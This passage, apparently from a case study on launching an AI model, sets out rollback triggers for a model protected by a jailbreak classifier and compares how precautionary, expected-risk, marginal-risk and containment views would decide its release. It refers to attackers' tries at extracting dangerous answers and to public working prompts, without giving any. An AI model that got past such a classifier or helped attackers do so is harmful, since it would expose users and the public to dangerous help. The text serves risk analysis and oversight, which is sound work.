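| Rollback triggers | A dangerous answer reaches a user; a working prompt appears in public; tries exceed 10,000 a month; the unfinished test produces a dangerous answer. On-call staff can withdraw the model without asking permission. |

The last entry authorizes on-call staff to act, because a trigger is of little use if they have to find an executive first. It also specifies when they should act, so that they don't dismiss an alert the way OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

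People who oppose the release would delay it because the company hasn't finished testing the classifier on prompts the engineers have never seen, and they count missing evidence against a launch. The low estimated chance of an attack wouldn't reassure them, because it relies on two specialists' opinions about something nobody has measured.

Those who weigh severity against exploitability and exposure could release the model to everyone on schedule, with the classifier in place, because the estimated chance of an attack, 0.075 per cent a year, is within the company's limit. They would have to accept that the estimate reaches twice the limit at the top of the ranges. Some of them would wait for the test results if a week's delay would do little harm.

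Someone who counts only marginal risk would also launch on schedule, and with more confidence. An attacker can get the same help from the open-weight model in 50 tries on average, without being monitored. If we exclude people who would have used that model anyway, the release adds at most about 0.75 to 3.75 successes a year at the expected number of tries. But someone who holds this view should want an outside laboratory to repeat the comparison.

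Advocates of containment would launch on the same day, but only to customers the company has vetted. The company would give everyone else access once the 75,000-run test finished without a dangerous answer. The people who had wanted to block the release would probably then agree to a full launch too.
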